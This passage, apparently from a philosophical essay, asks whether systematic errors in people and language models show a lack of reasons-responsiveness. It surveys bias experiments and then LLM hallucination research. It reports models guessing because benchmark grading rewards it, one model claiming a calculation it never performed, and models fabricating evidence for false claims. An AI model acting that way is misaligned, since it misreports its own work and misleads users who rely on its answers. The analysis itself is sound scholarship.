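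The two descriptions differ only in wording, since 400 deaths out of 600 leave 200 survivors. The gamble also saves 200 people on average, so a reasonable person could choose either programme. A preference that changes with the description is harder to defend. Tversky and Kahneman compare this to judging one mountain taller than its neighbour from one viewpoint and shorter from another.

In another experiment in the same paper, 150 students made two decisions together. They chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000, and between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss. Only 3% took the risky gain and the sure loss, although that is plainly the better pair:

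| Pair of choices | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and risky loss | win $240 | lose $760 |
| Risky gain and sure loss | win $250 | lose $750 |

When Tversky and Kahneman added up the amounts and offered the two combined gambles to 86 other students, all 86 chose the better one. So people notice and act on a decisive reason once it is in view, but many don't do the arithmetic that would reveal it.

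### Four cards

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the selection task, a puzzle with four cards that show D, K, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other.

The answer is D and 7. Either card could break the rule, since the D might not have a 3 on the back and the 7 might have a D. Turning over the 3 can't refute the rule, because the rule doesn't say that only Ds go with 3s. Stich (1985) reports in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* that only five of 128 university students solved a puzzle of this form. The most common mistakes correspond to choosing D and 3, or D alone.

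Wason and Shapiro (1971), in *Natural and contrived experience in a reasoning problem*, first tried to help 24 students by giving them practice with cards that would or wouldn't break the rule, but only seven then solved the task. Next they changed the subject matter. The experimenter claimed, "Every time I go to Manchester I travel by car", and the cards showed Manchester, Leeds, a car and a train. Ten of 16 students correctly picked Manchester and the train, compared with two of the 16 who had letters and numbers. Stich reports that 22 of 24 people succeeded when the rule was about how much postage a sealed envelope needed.

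Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* reports that the psychologists Griggs and Cox could not reproduce the effects of the travel and postage rules with American participants. But three-quarters of their participants succeeded with a rule about the legal drinking age, according to Nautilus magazine. People seem to do well when they know from experience what breaking the rule would look like. This is a real ability to follow reasons, but it is narrower than a general understanding of "if".

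### From biases to the denial that people act for reasons

*Reason and Rationality*, a survey of the debate, describes a pessimistic view that studies of human bias have "bleak implications". On this view, ordinary people lack the competence for many reasoning tasks and have to rely on simple heuristics.

The philosopher Emma Borg (2022) rejects the pessimists' conclusion in *In Defence of Individual Rationality*, but she finds two arguments for it in their work. One is that people often don't try to reason. Many psychologists divide thinking into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one, and hold that we rely on the automatic system unless something alerts us to a mistake. On this view, a student who goes by Linda's resemblance to a feminist hasn't weighed any reasons. The other is that people do try to reason, but do it badly in predictable ways. In one study, supporters and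 opponents of the death penalty considered the same inconclusive evidence, and each side took it to support what they already thought.

Borg also quotes the philosopher John Doris, who argues explicitly that biases can undermine agency. Suppose a patient agrees to an operation because the surgeon spoke of an 80% chance of survival, but would have refused if he had mentioned a 20% chance of death. She presumably wouldn't count the wording as a reason for having the operation. Doris calls such a cause a defeater, and says that a person isn't exercising agency when one is present. He thinks defeaters are common in everyday life, and that we're justified in saying someone exercised agency only if we can confidently rule them out in that particular case.

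We can't infer how common defeaters are from laboratory error rates. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, and they warn that the results are not an unbiased estimate of how common those errors are. In the disease experiment, the wording changed the share choosing the certain option by 50 percentage points. Even so, half the participants would have made the same choice under either wording, assuming it pushed nobody in the opposite direction. A cause that isn't a reason, such as wording, can tip a close decision without replacing the reasons that made it close. If the certain programme had saved 590 people, it would presumably have been popular under either wording.

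### Cohen's defence of human competence

In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that no experiment could show that normal people lack rational competence. As Stich reconstructs the argument, Cohen thinks the standards of good reasoning rest on people's intuitions about which particular inferences are right. Philosophers look for the simplest set of principles that fits most of these intuitions. A psychologist who wants to describe people's underlying competence has to systematise the same intuitions in the same way, so the psychologist's theory of competence must match the philosopher's theory of good reasoning. Cohen concludes that any mistakes people make are failures of performance, like slips of the tongue, which don't show that a speaker doesn't know the grammar of her language.

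Stich replies that competence in reasoning may vary from person to person, as grammar does between French and Korean speakers. Cohen's method would then yield several sets of standards, and he would have to say which is correct. If each person's competence sets their own standard, a stupid inference becomes correct for anyone whose competence permits it. Letting the majority decide is no better, since most people may reason badly about some matters. Stich thinks we do better to defer to the intuitions of experts in the relevant kind of reasoning.

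In his 1996 book *Without Good Reason*, Edward Stein attacks the claim that a theory of how people ought to reason must match a theory of their reasoning competence, meaning what their minds are equipped to do. We base standards of reasoning on philosophical argument and scientific knowledge as well as untutored intuitions, and may give up a popular intuition as a result. Such revisions give us no reason to change our description of people's competence. The standards can therefore differ from the competence, and how much they differ is a question for research.

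Stein's objection seems decisive against Cohen's claim that experiments cannot settle whether people are rational. Tversky and Kahneman asked 58 students to choose between two arguments about Linda, one pointing out that all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers and the other appealing to resemblance. The second argument is bad, but 65% of the students found it more convincing. We don't revise probability theory to match the majority's judgment. Still, some human errors may be failures of performance, as Cohen supposed. We can test this by removing the obstacle and seeing whether the error goes away. The error mostly went away in the health survey, but it was much harder to remove in the Linda problem.

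### Cherniak's minimal rationality

Perhaps the pessimists are measuring people against a standard that no finite creature could meet. Christopher Cherniak argued along these lines in *Minimal Rationality* (1986). An ideally rational agent would draw every useful conclusion from her beliefs and remove every contradiction among them. But if she had just 100 beliefs and checked them for consistency by going through each combination of truth and falsity, she would face 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations. At a billion a second, checking them all would take some 40 trillion years. Cherniak therefore requires only that an agent make some of the sound inferences her beliefs call for, eliminate some inconsistencies, and do some of the things her beliefs and desires make appropriate.

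This explains why contradictions among someone's beliefs don't show that she has no beliefs or isn't an agent. The same explanation fits some of the biases. Tversky and Kahneman point out that even an expert assessing how probable an event is can hardly rule out that some narrower event within it would seem more probable to her.

But Linda's case requires only one comparison between two sentences on the same page, so lack of computing time is a poor excuse for getting it wrong. Cherniak has to answer that the student still counts as an agent because they make enough other sound inferences. They surely do, but his standard of "some" sound inferences is too vague to settle how far an agent can fall short of the ideal.

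### Beliefs without perfect rationality

Another defence of human rationality starts from what it takes to have beliefs. Suppose a host says that walnuts would kill his guest, and that he is adding walnuts to the cake to keep the guest safe. Before crediting him with both beliefs, we would wonder whether we had misheard him or whether he meant something else by "walnuts". The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in the 1970s that, in general, we can interpret a person's words and behaviour only by finding beliefs that are largely true and consistent by our own standards. If we could find no such pattern, we would have no grounds for saying that the person had beliefs.

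Daniel Dennett has defended a stronger version. On Stich's reading, Dennett thinks that when we ascribe beliefs and desires to something, we assume that it believes what it ought to believe and acts rationally. On this view, we can't coherently describe the beliefs of someone who falls short of that standard. If that is right, no experiment could show that people infer irrationally, because a creature that did so wouldn't be inferring at all.

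Stich thinks the card experiments refute this. Many participants held mistaken beliefs about which cards they had to turn over, and defended them with some vigour. They understood the instructions, and we can coherently describe them as mistaken. Stich suggests that when we ascribe beliefs to other people, we assume only that they are relevantly similar to us. The errors that undermine such ascriptions are therefore the ones we can't imagine making ourselves.

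This is a good objection to Dennett's demand for full rationality, but a weaker one to Davidson's. To say that the participants chose the wrong cards, we have to suppose that they knew what a card was, understood the rule and wanted to answer correctly, so we already treat them as rational in many respects. Davidson's view therefore implies that anyone who has beliefs is largely rational, but not that they are rational about probability or any other particular subject.

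Stich also attributes to Dennett the argument that evolution must have made us rational because true beliefs help animals survive. He answers with experiments in which researchers fed rats food with a distinctive flavour and made them ill with radiation. The rats avoided the flavour from then on. In the wild, rats with this tendency might be wrong more often than not about which food made them ill and still benefit from it, because eating one poisonous meal can matter more than missing many harmless ones. Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal reproduce, so our evolutionary history alone is weak evidence that we reason well.

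### Borg's defence of reasons-responsiveness

In her book *Acting for Reasons*, Borg (2024) defends a more moderate claim than Cohen's. She thinks adults typically act for the reasons they have, though not always well. In an interview with Mölder (2025), *We Are Reasons-Responsive Creatures*, she supports this with an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Someone phones to ask whether you will give a lecture, and you say you will be on the three o'clock flight next Thursday. On Thursday, you both turn up at the airport. If the meeting did fail, the airline would more likely be at fault than either of you. A few words were enough for each of you to predict what the other would do, on the assumption that people act on what they believe and want.

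One of Borg's answers to the experiments is that participants often respond sensibly to what the experimenter seems to be telling them. Describing Linda's student politics suggests that they matter. Similarly, a surgeon who chooses to mention an 80% chance of survival suggests that the odds are good, while one who mentions a 20% chance of death suggests that the risk is serious, so a patient who reacts differently to the two may be responding to real information.

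This explanation is plausible for the surgeon, who presumably knows more than the patient. It explains only part of the Linda results, because many people still made the error on the rating scale, with the "whether or not" wording, and in the bet. Borg herself accepts that a conjunction can't be more probable than one of its parts, though she suggests other ways participants might have understood the question. The explanation also doesn't help with the pair of decisions about money, where everybody had the exact amounts.

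Borg also doubts that there is a separate automatic system that pessimists can blame for people's errors. Heuristics are rules, so following rules doesn't distinguish logical thinking from automatic thinking. Speed and effort don't either, since most people can add 15 and 5 instantly, with no more effort than it takes to give the wrong answer about Linda. So a judgement can be quick and effortless and still be a response to reasons.

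Borg's most important answer, in the interview with Mölder, distinguishes two senses of "heuristic". If a heuristic is a habit that operates without regard to reasons, then someone who acts on it is not responding to reasons, as when a driver sets off for the office on her day off because she always turns left at the lights. But a heuristic may also be a rule of thumb for deciding on limited evidence. We judge how far away things are partly by how blurred they look, which works well enough on a clear day and misleads us in the rain. Blur is evidence of distance, so a person who relies on it is responding to a reason, although she neglects others. Borg adds that because heuristics of this sort are based on evidence, we can praise someone for using a good one and blame her for using a poor one.

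Whether this makes people rational depends on the standard. Borg thinks the pessimists assume that a rational person considers all the evidence, follows logic and probability theory, and aims for the best possible result. She prefers a form of bounded rationality, an idea that goes back to Herbert Simon in the 1950s. On this view, a rational person looks for a solution that is good enough, considers some of the evidence, and uses a method that suits the problem. For example, someone who has heard of Detroit but not Lakewood can use that fact to guess, correctly, that Detroit is the bigger city. The psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that under some conditions this method beats one that uses more information.

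Borg treats biased reasoning the same way. A shopper who has decided on a Honda and skips the Toyota advertisements saves her attention for other decisions. People usually have some reason for what they already believe, and changing one's mind takes effort, so some stubbornness is reasonable. In the card task, turning over the 3 can't refute the rule, but finding a D on its other side could make the rule more probable. Borg admits that stubbornness can become a refusal to face facts, and that we have to judge case by case when it does. She also concedes that cult members who believe more firmly after the world did not end on the predicted date may not be reasoning, and that no one needs to claim they are.

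Fischer and Ravizza's method of varying the reasons can help test whether a judgement comes from a blind habit or a rule of thumb. In the Linda experiments, Tversky and Kahneman also described a man called Bill, who was unimaginative and good at mathematics, and people judged him likely to be an accountant. So people's judgements follow the evidence in the description. Someone who makes the Linda error responds to that evidence but misses the logical relation between the two statements, which should override it. The disease problem is more awkward for Borg, because people's answers changed with the wording although the reasons apparently stayed the same. Unless the wording conveyed some information, the people whose choice depended on it failed to be guided by reasons.

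Borg's standard should also require that what a person considers bears on the question, and that they would stop relying on it if they learned it was misleading. A gambler who bets on a horse because it has his daughter's name doesn't meet the first condition, because the name has no bearing on which horse will win. The second condition applies to a driver who judges distance by how blurred things look. If she allows for the rain, she is using blur as evidence, but if she could never do so, even when told, she is closer to acting out of habit. With this addition, Borg's account gives a convincing reason to deny that relying on heuristics in itself prevents people from being guided by reasons.

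### What the parity reply can take from the human case

If Borg is broadly right, systematic error is compatible with being guided by reasons, so a system's predictable mistakes of judgement don't show that it can't respond to reasons. This reply depends on her conclusion, or one like it. Someone who agrees with Doris can accept that people and machines are alike in their errors and infer that agency is rarer in both than we thought.

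The human case doesn't show that other systems that make errors are guided by reasons. There is plenty of evidence besides puzzle scores that people can be guided by reasons. All 86 students chose the better gamble once they could see that it was better. The doctors recognised their mistake when someone pointed it out. Training in statistics reduced the error about Linda. Every day, millions of people meet as arranged because each can rely on the other to act on a reason. Anyone who claims the same of another system needs comparable evidence about that system.

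Bayes' rule makes the difference exact:

odds of capacity after the errors = odds before × P(errors | capacity) ÷ P(errors | no capacity)

Suppose, for illustration, that a pattern of errors occurs in half of the systems that have a capacity and in all of those that lack it. Observing the errors then halves the odds that a system has the capacity. If other evidence had put the odds that people have it at 99 to 1, they drop to 49.5 to 1, which is still a probability of 98%. If we started at even odds for an unfamiliar system, the same errors lower the probability to 33%. So one can consistently doubt that the unfamiliar system has the capacity while remaining confident that people do, even though both make the same errors.

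The reply also has to be made subject by subject. A person who responds to reasons about travel and money may not respond to them in abstract card puzzles, and failing the puzzles casts little doubt on her reasoning about travel and money. On Stich's account of belief, the reply is most persuasive for mistakes we can imagine making ourselves, and becomes less persuasive as the mistakes become stranger.

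Cappelen and Dever also argue that some human biases presuppose a mind. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, presupposes beliefs. The sunk cost fallacy, persisting with a project because of what one has already put into it, presupposes desires and intentions. A critic who accuses a system of either, in the ordinary sense, therefore grants that it has a mind of some sort, and can't use the accusation to show that it has none.

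A critic who grants that a language model has confirmation bias hasn't yet granted that reasons guide it. Something can be biased without believing anything, as a kitchen scale is when it always reads 20 grams too high. The critic can also mean that the model's output is lopsided in the way a person's judgement would be, and leave open what produces it. And even if the model has beliefs, it might hold them for no reason.

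## Hallucination and whether models track the truth

A guest's allergy can guide a host only if she knows about it, or at least has evidence of it. Language models often lack the relevant fact and answer anyway. Researchers call the result a hallucination, meaning a fluent but false or unsupported statement presented as fact.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. These dates were plausible, unlike the wild answers behind the Off the Rails objection. But a system that gives three different birthdays for one man doesn't seem to track when he was born, and a critic may suspect that facts don't control its correct answers either.

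### How pretraining produces false statements

A base model learns which continuations of a text are probable. It can learn from thousands of biographies that a date follows "was born on", but Kalai's date of birth only from a text that states it. If the training data contain no such text, the model will still assign most of the probability to dates, and the date it produces will probably be wrong.

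Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this by comparing two tasks, writing valid statements and judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the second task if we count it as accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Suppose there are |V| valid statements and |E| plausible but false ones, and set the threshold at 1/|E|. Half of the test consists of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and half of false ones picked at random. Then:

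error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the training data. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling some probabilities up or down.

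The factor of two arises because a false statement has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model accepts it only if its probability of generating it is above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Wrongly rejecting valid statements also leads the model to generate falsehoods. A calibrated model puts about as much probability on statements below the threshold as the training data do, and when most of those statements are false, most of that probability goes to falsehoods.

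A model with no information about someone's birthday might give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date's probability is just below that, so the model rejects them all, including the right one. The right date makes up half the test, so the error rate in judging is 50%. The model accepts nothing, so δ is zero. The formula then gives an error rate in writing of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is what we'd expect from guessing at random.

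The proof assumes that the training data contain no falsehoods. Real data contain many, which models may repeat, but cleaning the data would not solve the problem.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the hallucination rate depends on how often each fact appears in the training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a base model's hallucination rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 birds in a birdwatcher's notebook belong to species she has recorded only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that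 appear once indicates how many are missing from the data. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times.

Other errors come from the limits of the type of model used. An old type of language model that looked only at the previous two words couldn't tell "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of". If both came up equally often, it would choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues suspect that something similar explains invented references. Other texts usually mention a published work several times, but a neural network still stores titles less reliably than a database does.

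None of this makes hallucination inevitable. A program that answers from a fixed list and says "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, though it would be useless at predicting text. The theorem explains where the tendency to make things up comes from, but later training can teach a model to decline to answer.

### Why later training leaves some guessing in place

Later training reduces hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models works against this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

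Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and each can answer 60 correctly without guessing. On each of the other 40, a guess has a one-in-four chance of being right. One model leaves all 40 blank, while the other guesses and gets 10 right and 30 wrong.

| Points lost per wrong answer | Careful model (60 right, 40 declined) | Guesser (70 right, 30 wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
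| 3 | 60 | −20 |

In general, if an answer has a probability p of being right and a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score for answering is

p − L(1 − p)

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and declining earns zero, then answering has the higher expected score only when p, the probability of being right, is greater than L/(1 + L). With no penalty, a model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. With a penalty of one point, it should answer only when p is above 50%, and with a penalty of three points, only when p is above 75%.

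Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave some. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than its GPT-5-mini. Yet o4-mini answers nearly everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time, whereas GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer. Developers who use such scores to choose between models and training methods will tend to favour guessing.

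The arithmetic shows that guessing raises a model's expected score under this kind of grading, but not how much of the guessing we see is due to the grading. One way to test this explanation is to tell models that wrong answers will be penalized and see whether they guess less.

### What models do when the stakes change

Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models of late 2025. Their published scores imply these results when the prompt did not mention grading:

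| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

Gemini 3 Pro answered the most questions correctly and declined the least often, so having a lot of knowledge and recognising its limits are separate abilities. GPT-5.5, a later model released in April 2026, shows the same combination. The technology site Live in the Future reports that it reached 57% on a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience, the highest accuracy any model had achieved on it. When it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one instead of declining nearly nine times out of ten, or on somewhat over a third of all the questions.

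Models also differ in how readily they decline. In April 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested whether models invent the names of software packages. GPT-5.4-mini refused 31.5% of the requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 18.8%, but Claude Haiku 4.5, from the same company as Sonnet, refused only 1.3%.

In the SimpleQA experiment, Kalai and colleagues also told the four models how they would be graded. All four declined to answer more often as the credit for declining rose. Under a rule equivalent to losing one point per wrong answer, Grok 4's average score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 points per question once the prompt stated the rule, and the other three models improved too. But under a rule equivalent to losing three points, all four scored lower than if they had declined every question, which means fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right.

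So these models respond to a reason for caution when the prompt states it, though not strongly enough. This is better evidence of responsiveness than the guessing itself, because a model can take into account a rule stated in its prompt. If training has simply made a model prone to guess, the scoring rule explains the habit as natural selection explains an instinct, and the model need not take that rule into account. But few users state a rule, and a receptive agent ought to notice without being told that a wrong answer about a lift's weight limit could be dangerous.

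### When a familiar name switches off the refusal

Not knowing the answer is a reason to decline, so we can ask whether models are receptive to their own ignorance. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes part of how this works in one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers looked for patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, called features, and traced how these features affect one another.

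The researchers found that the model declines to answer by default, a result they call counter-intuitive. Features that lead to "I can't answer" are active for any question, but features for well-known people and things suppress them. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activates the suppressing features and the model answers "basketball". It declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model answered that he plays chess.

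Even without interference, a familiar name may switch off the refusal when the model has little other information. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on neural networks that he didn't write. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, it declined to answer. The finding comes from a handful of prompts, and the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, but the interventions show that these features affect whether it answers.

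The model is therefore using familiarity as evidence that it knows the answer. People do the same when they infer that Detroit is bigger than Lakewood because they have heard of Detroit. Familiarity is a reasonable guide, since names that appear often usually appear alongside facts about them, but it fails for people whose names are better known than their work. The model's receptivity to its own ignorance is limited, because it relies on familiarity even in such cases, where a more receptive agent would stop trusting it.

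The wording of a question also affects how often models hallucinate. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that don't exist. They hallucinated 33.4% of the time when asked what the concept meant, but only 16.2% when asked whether it existed. Asking for a meaning presupposes that there is one, and the models often answered as if there were. Rates ranged from 7.3% to 73.3% across the six main models, most of them small. But the models that declined most often for invented concepts also tended to decline fairly often for real ones, so part of their good record was due to general caution. A model that declined every question would never hallucinate, but its refusals wouldn't show any sensitivity to its own ignorance.

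Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for such sensitivity inside ten smaller models. Just before a model produced its first word, they compared its strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin something like "I don't know". When they compared an answerable question with an unanswerable one, the model leaned more towards answering the answerable question about 81% of the time on average. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Components in the earlier layers pushed towards answering, and components in the later layers pushed towards abstaining, but often too weakly to outweigh them.

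Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than knowledge. A small program that read the relevant components was 12.2 percentage points better than the models themselves at deciding when to answer, so the models contained information about their ignorance that their answers didn't reflect. Some hallucinations are therefore failures to use information the model contains, but others may not be, because the program made mistakes too.

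### The charge of indifference to truth

Some philosophers think the word "hallucination" is too generous, because it suggests a system that normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, instead use a term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguishes a bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true, from a liar, who knows the truth and tries to lead you away from it.

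Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT's purpose is to produce text that looks human-written, and that it produces false statements in the same way as true ones. They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for the truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is trying to do. They are confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit, but whether it also produces hard bullshit depends on whether it has intentions.

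This is a more serious challenge than the argument from failure because it doesn't depend on how many errors models make. If it is right, then even when a model's statements are true, the facts aren't why the model made them, much as Ben left walnuts out of the cake because the shop had none.

Borg defends human reasons-responsiveness, but she too is sceptical about language models. In a passage that Cappelen and Dever quote, she observes that models mix plausible falsehoods with truths and then fabricate evidence for the falsehoods. She concludes that "the norm of LLM outputs is plausibility not truth". She thinks the models' sentences have meanings, but that we shouldn't count them as assertions.

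Cappelen and Dever reply that ChatGPT does aim at truth. They start with how other things get their aims. Hearts aim to circulate blood because natural selection favoured hearts that did, and a juicer aims to extract juice because its designer meant it to. Neither explanation quite fits a language model, which has no ancestors and whose weights nobody designed one by one. But training resembles natural selection in the relevant way, since it keeps the weights that score well and changes those that don't. The people who wrote the training text were mostly trying to say true things, so the trained model mostly produces true text. Cappelen and Dever conclude that truth has become its aim, much as a child learns to tell the truth from people who mostly do. They don't think fabrications rule this out, because people also produce plenty of bullshit and we still think they aim at truth.

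They are right that training can give a system an aim, but their account of which aim pretraining gives is less convincing. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the text, whatever its author intended, so a model does well by continuing an astronomy textbook with truths and a flat-earth pamphlet with falsehoods. When no text supplies the fact, as with an unlisted birthday, pretraining still favours producing a date. For base models, Borg's description seems more accurate.

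Later training changes what counts as success. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Mollo and Millière that this training can give a model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world, particularly when developers adjust the model to human preferences. How well this works must depend on what people reward. Training favours internal states that track the facts if people check those facts, but it favours what Borg describes if they reward whatever sounds convincing.

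Grading answers as right or wrong encourages guessing, but it rewards only guesses that turn out to be true. A student who guesses in an exam may be hiding how unsure she is, but she badly wants to be right, so she isn't indifferent to truth, as a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense is. To the extent that such grading shapes a model, it produces one that also seeks true answers, and whose fault is carelessness about admitting ignorance rather than indifference to truth.

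A single model can also behave differently from one task to the next. Anthropic's researchers found that when Claude had to work out the square root of 0.64, it internally computed the square root of 64 as a step. When it had to give the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily calculate, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of, which they call bullshitting. So indifference to truth may be a feature of particular answers more than of the model as a whole.

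### Why a representation must be capable of error

A sceptic could also deny that anything in a model is about birthdays, capitals or papers. The model's false statements support this less directly than they might seem to, because a state that could never be wrong wouldn't represent anything.

Millière and Buckner use a frog to explain why. Suppose a state in the frog's brain makes it snap, and flies usually trigger this state but bees sometimes do. If the state represented whatever triggers it, it would represent "fly or bee", and the frog would never be mistaken. To say that the frog mistakes a bee for a fly, we need to say what the state is supposed to detect. Many philosophers appeal to the state's function, which comes from a history of selection. If evolution preserved the state because it helped frogs catch flies, then the frog is mistaken when a bee triggers it.

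The state must also carry information about the feature, and the system must use that information. Researchers can test both conditions in a language model. Suppose a model writes "are" after a singular subject. Researchers can train a probe to read from the model's internal activity whether the subject is singular or plural, then apply it to the faulty sentence. If the probe's output is "plural", they can change the activity to "singular", leave everything else alone, and see whether the model now writes "is". If it does, this is good but not conclusive evidence that the model had represented the subject as plural and that this caused the mistake.

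If the probe detects "singular" but the model still writes "are", the model probably had the information and something later went wrong. If no probe can find the information, or if changing it makes no difference, there is no evidence that the model represented the subject's number in that sentence, although researchers may have looked in the wrong place. To conclude from a successful correction that a state can be in error, researchers also need an account of the state's function, which the experiment doesn't supply.

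The same method works for facts about the world. Researchers asked Anthropic's model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it activated features for Texas before arriving at Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento", which is wrong for Dallas but correct for California. The model was much like Clara, who left out the walnuts because she was mistaken about which friend had the allergy.

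### Three kinds of false answer

Two identical false sentences can therefore have quite different implications for whether reasons guide a model.

Some errors come from a wrong belief, or something that works like one, and the model acts sensibly on it. We would expect the model to repeat such an error when asked again, to carry it over to related questions, and to correct all of these answers once the underlying state is corrected. The error shows that the model has the wrong information, but not that information fails to guide it, just as Clara's mistake doesn't show that she can't respond to reasons.

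When a model guesses because answering tends to be rewarded, nothing determines which answer it gives. Such answers should change from one attempt to the next, and become rarer when the prompt penalises errors. An experiment by Kalai and colleagues gives an idea of how common they are. They had each model answer twice and replaced its answer with an abstention unless it judged the two answers consistent. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of all questions, while its right answers fell only from 49% to 42%. So about two-thirds of its errors were answers that it didn't give consistently. The remaining third may be false beliefs, or guesses that happened to match. A model that guesses is still receptive to reasons if it would give the right answer once it had the evidence, but it isn't receptive enough to its own ignorance.

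The most damaging case is output that no relevant fact controls. Suppose a model keeps giving random birth dates for a person even when the prompt includes the birth certificate, and however high the stakes are. Those dates are no more about that person than numbers from a lottery machine, and any correct one is luck. Such answers count directly against receptivity to reasons, at least on that subject.

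The model gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, so it did not have a settled false belief. The dates could be guesses or uncontrolled output, and we can't tell which from these answers. To find out, one would have to ask again after giving the model a page that states his birthday or increasing the penalty for a mistake.

### False memory in people

People also make things up sincerely. In *Creating False Memories*, the psychologists Roediger and McDermott (1995) read students lists of words that were all related to one missing word. One list, for example, had "bed", "rest", "awake" and "tired" but not "sleep". When the students wrote down what they had heard, they included the missing word 40% of the time, compared with 65% for words on the list. In a second experiment, with longer lists, they included the missing word 55% of the time, and many said they remembered hearing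 it.

Few people would conclude from these errors that the students were indifferent to which words they had heard. The errors also depended closely on the words in the list. A list of words related to "sleep" produced a false memory of "sleep", and a list related to "needle" produced a false memory of "needle". The students had picked up the theme correctly but lost track of which related words they had heard.

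Claude made a similar mistake when it credited the paper to Karpathy. The paper was real and in his field, so what the model had learned about him apparently narrowed the answer down, though not far enough. An invented birthday is less like a false memory, because nothing about the man seems to have narrowed the date down to June or July. The parity reply therefore has some force for errors like the misattributed paper, but much less for errors like the invented birthday. The nearest human equivalent of the invented birthday is a student bluffing in an exam, and she usually knows that she is bluffing.

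## Contradiction, unstable answers and failure to act on a judgement

Anna could know that her guest is allergic to walnuts and still not be guided by that fact when she bakes. If she said that walnuts were dangerous to him but, when the question was reworded, that they were safe, nobody could predict what she would put in the cake. Her knowledge would be of little use if she gave it up whenever someone asked "Are you sure?" She might prefer lemon cake to walnut, chocolate to lemon, and walnut to chocolate, so whichever she baked, she would prefer another. Or she might decide to bake a lemon cake and then bake a walnut one.

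Language models show versions of all these failures. They answer equivalent questions differently, change their answers when users object without giving a reason, state inconsistent probabilities and preferences, and judge one option best but choose another.

### The same question in different words

Millière and Buckner report that superficial changes to the wording of a task can make a model's performance collapse. In Jiang and Zhai's experiment, rewording the same facts often turned GPT-4.1's right answers into wrong ones. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein describes an older example, the reversal curse. A model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" couldn't answer the question "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" GPT-4 made this kind of error much less often than GPT-3.

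Contradictions threaten the attribution of belief in a way that false answers don't. We attribute beliefs partly to explain and predict what someone does. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account, on which someone who believes a thing is inclined to do whatever would generally get her what she wants, supposing that this belief and her others are true. Clara's false belief about her guest fits this account. It explains why she leaves out the walnuts, and we can predict that she would also check the bread and warn anyone bringing dessert. But if she did these things only when someone used the word "allergic", and served walnuts when someone asked what was "safe", attributing the belief to her would help us predict very little, and we would do better to list her reactions to each wording.

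### Four conditions for belief

Since a model's behaviour is an unreliable guide, one could look for beliefs among its internal states. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that such a state should meet:

- accuracy: it is mostly right about settled facts that the model could be expected to have learned;
- coherence: it respects logical relations, such as that between a statement and its negation, and stays the same under rewording;
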